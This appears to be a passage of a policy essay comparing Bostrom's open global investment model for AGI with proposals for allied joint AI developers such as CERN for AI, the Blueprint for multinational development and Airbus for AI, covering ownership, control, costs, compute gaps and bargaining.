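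A company can start under existing corporate law and raise private money, whereas a government project needs enormous public funding and a new organisation. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an overview of Bostrom's proposal, estimates that setting up open global investment would take months, while projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat would take years. Many of the overview's ratings are its own judgements, not Bostrom's.

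Bostrom expects AI companies and their investors to prefer his model to a Manhattan Project that took over their work. He also thinks the model would concentrate power less, because the company and the government could each block the other, and because a civilian company is more open than a project run by security agencies.

A project like CERN would have more trouble with spies because it would employ people from many countries, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection. This would be a problem for AI models that are dangerous to release, though it isn't one for particle physics.

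Intelsat is the closest of the three to Bostrom's model, because its members also invested money and earned a return. But Bostrom wants private investors as well as governments, partly to protect everyone's property. Multinational companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as investors, because those families will oppose a seizure. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares in AGI Corp could protect its foreign shareholders in the same way.

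Some countries might still prefer an Intelsat for AGI. A partnership between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and it might not have to pay American tax on other countries' profits. At the current federal rate of 21%, AGI Corp would keep $79 of every $100 it earned in the United States, before any tax on dividends. Bostrom accepts that China might close its own projects in favour of a joint intergovernmental one but not an American company, though he thinks both are unlikely.

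The model is practical largely because it changes so little. Companies that already sell shares would need few reforms, but they would also keep competing much as they do now. Bostrom says governments could add safety rules or international agreements. Any slowing of a race would have to come mostly from those additions, which would face many of the same political obstacles as other plans.

### What foreign shareholders would control

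#### Expropriation

The US government has great power over defence contractors even though it rarely owns them. It is their main customer, places officials in their factories, restricts foreign investment and can make them fill its orders first. Bostrom thinks AGI companies could be even easier to take over. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in politically important districts, but an AGI company might have huge profits and few employees, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs.

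He suggests protecting investors through treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the data centres in the United States. The data centres would run only while they received signed messages from enough of the key holders. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs. This arrangement resembles the kill switches in Intelsat for AGI and has the same weaknesses.

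Critics doubt that the United States can make a believable promise to leave the companies alone. Bostrom replies that investors still eagerly buy American bonds, so they must expect the country to keep its financial commitments. But repaying a loan is much less of a sacrifice than giving up control of AGI. Senator Sanders's bill would give the US government half of each leading AI company, cutting a foreign fund's 2% stake to 1%. The bill is unlikely to pass, but it shows that a government could take foreign investors' property without a military seizure.

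#### Votes without control

Even secure shares may carry little influence. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares were Class C, with 1,000 votes each, and the rest were Class A, with one vote each, the Class C shareholders would have 1,000/(1,000 + 99), or about 91%, of the votes.

Anthropic's public offering is a real example. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a trust whose trustees can't directly own the company's stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by another company, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing this power, which ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

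Letting founders keep control through special share classes may help safety. Ordinary shareholders may want faster growth, and a board that doesn't answer to them can more easily accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Bostrom suggests such shares as a way for founders to protect a company's mission. But the more control the founders keep, the less influence a foreign government has over the company by voting its shares.

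Ordinary companies have a milder version of the problem. The American asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the shareholder votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares this to voters delegating decisions to politicians, though people who own an index fund don't elect its managers.

#### The host government

Owning a company's shares doesn't guarantee the right to use its products. The June 2026 order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models without taking anyone's property, so a foreign shareholder could have kept every share and still lost access. Bostrom thinks a host government might restrict sales for security reasons. Dividends would compensate other countries for some of the economic loss, but those countries couldn't use them to buy the military or hacking capabilities the host withheld.

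The host government's influence would probably grow during an intelligence explosion, leaving foreign shareholders with the least say when the most important decisions were being made. Bostrom thinks regulation alone would be too slow at that point, so the company and the government might have to work together unusually closely. Officials could join an oversight board, work inside the company or form a partnership with it.

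They could also refuse to let the company operate in their countries, put pressure on Washington or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, they might also be able to sue it in American courts. A large trading bloc could use these methods more effectively than a small country with a few shares.

Another objection, made by Wei Dai and quoted in *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, is that the model would enrich company leaders and early investors who had increased the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't want to punish people afterwards for responding to current incentives, but says the model could include higher taxes. A tax paid after AGI is built would share the profits but do little to stop a reckless company from building AGI in the first place.

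### Three designs for a joint developer

If owning part of an American company gives other countries too little control, they could found a developer together. The main designs put either research, political independence or commercial success first.

The International Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from early 2025, calls for a European-led institution to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and researchers at many other institutions, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have strengths in AI but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining national laboratories and companies into one business. In the table, GB200s are Nvidia "superchips", each containing two AI processors.

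| | CERN for AI | The *Blueprint* | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | No fixed list | Ten named countries, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, and others |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | No total | No total; about $150,000 of computing for a pilot |
| Compute | About 200,000 GB200s | Members' data centres, including the EU's planned "gigafactories" | Members' public supercomputers |
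| Goal | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and useful applications | Models at or near the frontier that members control | A commercial rival to the leading companies |

About €25 billion of the budget for CERN for AI would go to data centres. Reddel and Pataki estimate in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the project would need 200,000 GB200 chips, on no more than five campuses, to compete with leading companies by 2026. At least a quarter of the project's resources would support basic research, for example on how models reach their answers. It would back risky projects in the hope that a few would succeed, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. At first it would publish its models, but license more dangerous ones to trusted companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers.

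Representatives of the member countries would decide the institution's overall strategy and leave daily decisions to its managers. Trusted countries could become full members, while others could join only less sensitive work. To start quickly, the institution would use an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, used this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC then struggled to hire and had only 36 staff in 2023. That is a bad sign for an institution that would have to compete with Google for researchers.

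Tan and colleagues think research consortia like CERN for AI have the wrong incentives because they have no pressing need to make a product people want. In their plan, countries would share the expensive first stage of training and sell access under one brand, and a national company or laboratory in each country would adapt the models to local languages and needs. They would begin with two laboratories, a ten-person team and a three-month pilot using 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 46 chips running continuously over that period. The pilot would test whether the laboratories could work together but would reveal little about whether they could build a frontier model.

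Airbus could count on a few national airlines, which governments could encourage to buy its aircraft, but AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, who can easily choose an American service. Tan and colleagues found that the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. They also warn that governments may favour their own companies over good products. They want the business to avoid permanent national quotas and to have a plan for closing if it fails.

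The *Blueprint* gives the least detail about organisation and is the most optimistic about reaching the frontier. It notes that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to return home.

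### Whether the frontier is within reach

The *Blueprint* projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest group of AI chips will cost $20.6 billion. Several countries could share these costs, but a frontier developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, and buy better chips every few years.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the full cost at about $500 billion over four years, though he stresses that the figures are rough. He wrote it just after the June order had persuaded him that it was becoming more likely that allies wouldn't be able to rely on American AI.

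| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Using other computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with research | $3 billion |

This is over seven times as many processors as CERN for AI would have, and about nine times its annual budget. The staff would include about 150 senior researchers, paid $5–8 million a year because a public project couldn't offer them shares likely to rise sharply in value. The payments to reduce opposition would subsidise electricity and compensate people the project harmed. Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model about two years after it began, if all went well.

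Pooling existing chips wouldn't be enough. By the *Blueprint*'s figures for October 2025, the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000, about a fourteenth as many. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a developer with a fourteenth as much is

ln 14/ln 4 ≈ 1.9 years

behind. The comparison with a single company is kinder. If the largest American developer had a quarter of the country's chips, the gap would be about 11 months. But the six countries would have to take every chip away from the businesses and universities that now use them. The *Blueprint* hopes that better algorithms could make up some of the difference, as DeepSeek's did in China. Leicht considers this a long shot, since richer developers can look for the same improvements.

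The United States could also refuse to sell the chips. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials in return, and count on Nvidia to lobby for continued sales. This would use up leverage that might otherwise get the allies better access to American AI. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members good deals to leave the coalition. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join while they depend on American protection.

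Leicht rejects the option of a cheaper developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that if the United States lets its allies use frontier models, they can simply buy access. If it doesn't, a company that is behind won't protect them, and it will have a harder time copying the best models without access to them. This argument leaves out cases in between, such as a temporary loss of access. The controls of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and a slightly worse model would help a hospital or tax office that lost an American one for that long. Leicht accepts that such companies have some uses, but doesn't think those uses justify a huge joint project.

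His own plan is partly an argument against doing this. He doubts that governments will risk $500 billion on something they still regard as speculative, and for now he prefers agreements that secure access to American models.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that these countries can't match the United States or China in every part of AI, but argues that they can avoid complete dependence. It recommends "modular sovereignty", building alternatives where losing access would do the most damage and relying on partners for the rest. Countries would share large training runs and some research but control their own applications. They would concentrate on AI for uses such as power grids, hospitals, railways and defence, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments could promise to buy from one another's companies so that those companies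 have reliable customers.

This plan is more realistic because it doesn't depend on winning a race to AGI. It could stop another government from switching off a country's power grid, but it wouldn't give the country a say in how the leading companies built superintelligence. It would also be expensive. Brookings expects a credible effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

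### What governments have funded

A European CERN for AI has had political support since at least July 2024, when European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would propose a research council to pool Europe's resources (The Next Web, 2024). The largest sums since then are for data centres. *EU plans $30 billion investment in gigawatt AI data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the EU had already allocated €10 billion to 13 smaller sites and planned another €20 billion for gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each.

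In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven gigafactories. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings notes that the public commitment has shrunk since early 2025. The *Blueprint* had counted on five gigafactories by 2027, which now looks optimistic given how late the bidding began.

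Private companies are building data centres in Europe too. The Good Lobby describes a German site with 10,000 chips and a Portuguese one where Microsoft and a partner plan to have more than 66,000 by late 2027. A data centre in Portugal is useful to Portugal, but if an American company runs it, the US government may still be able to influence who can use it.

Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips for models that control robots and industrial machines. South Korea supports several competing groups of model developers. According to its science ministry, it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Both are serious national programmes, but neither is a joint frontier developer. Noetra's planned cluster would have less than 1% of the chips Leicht thinks a frontier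 project would need.

Other countries could spend the same money on shares. CERN for AI's €35 billion (about $41 billion) would have bought about 2.3% of Anthropic at its first-day price. Leicht's $500 billion would have bought about 29%, if such a large purchase hadn't pushed up the price. The countries would have owned part of a company already at the frontier, but its founders would still have outvoted them.

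### What another developer would change

Reddel and Pataki argue that CERN for AI would avoid the dangerous competition between companies because it would work for society instead of shareholders. But they also want it to catch up with those companies. Governments that had spent €35 billion on catching up would be embarrassed to fall behind, so they might press the project's managers to hurry, much as investors would press a company's.

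In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 75% with three racing laboratories to 81% with four or five. Even without a race, a sixth developer with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would raise the total risk from about 23% to 26%. The increase would be smaller if the new developer stayed well behind the frontier or mainly did safety research.

A successful joint developer could also shrink the American lead. Leicht wants to recruit from the leading companies partly because their researchers would bring knowledge of the companies' methods, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of China and three months ahead of the joint developer. If the company paused for more than three months, it could lose its lead over the joint developer even if it stayed ahead of China. The founding governments could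 reduce this problem by promising to pause the joint developer's work whenever the American companies verifiably paused theirs.

The US president would have less control over a foreign developer than over American ones. The president could give every American company the same order, but a developer in Europe could refuse it, and its experts could help other countries recognise an AI-assisted seizure of power. This protection works only if the developer has models close to the frontier and doesn't depend on chips or cloud services that the US government can cut off.

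Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, and the chance that a small group seizes power if AI doesn't is also 10%. The total risk is then 19%. If adding another developer raises the risk of an AI takeover to 12%, the risk of a small group seizing power has to fall below about 8% for the total to improve. If it falls only to 9%, the total rises to about 20%. A developer too weak to resist the leading companies can therefore increase the total risk if it has dangerous models that might escape control or fall into the wrong hands.

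The project could also help its members bargain. Suppose the United States and its allies could create something worth 100 points together, while separately the United States would get 60 and the allies 10. If they split the gain of 30 equally, the allies get 25. If having their own developer means the allies would get 25 without a deal, the gain from cooperating falls to 15, and splitting it equally gives them 32.5. The allies get better terms, but both sides have less reason to agree. If the project is strong enough to win concessions, its members might also prefer to stay independent.

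The United States might see such a project as a threat. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft says countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, can't also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its main target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether officials will send it, but the wording could also cover an independent project among allies.

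### When it could join a coalition

A joint developer could later join an international project like MacAskill's. The best time to join would probably be after it had produced models good enough to interest the United States but before AI had automated most AI research. By then the allies would have researchers, data centres and experience of working together, and American companies would still need the allies' chip-making machines. If the allies waited until an intelligence explosion had begun, their developer might quickly become obsolete.

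A crisis could also give allies a chance to negotiate a merger. If an accident persuaded American leaders that the companies had to slow down, they might want an allied project to slow down too. The allies could offer to merge their project with the American effort in return for votes on training and military use. Without a crisis, Washington would be harder to persuade, especially if the allied project was behind and the United States expected to win alone.

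The founding agreement would have to allow for this. Leicht wants countries that leave early to lose their investment, so that the United States can't tempt them away one by one. But this rule could obstruct a merger unless the members could vote to move the whole project into a coalition together. CERN for AI might require a supermajority of both its founders and all its members for that decision. In Airbus for AI, private shareholders in the national companies might also have to agree.

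The monopoly that Forethought wants would require the American companies to join the coalition's project or stop training frontier models outside it. Merging the two sides' data centres alone wouldn't end the race. Bostrom similarly argues that a CERN for AGI would need a binding agreement among all capable countries to prevent rival projects. If the allies merged their developer with only one American company, the number of projects would fall back to what it was before the allies started theirs, and the remaining companies would keep racing.
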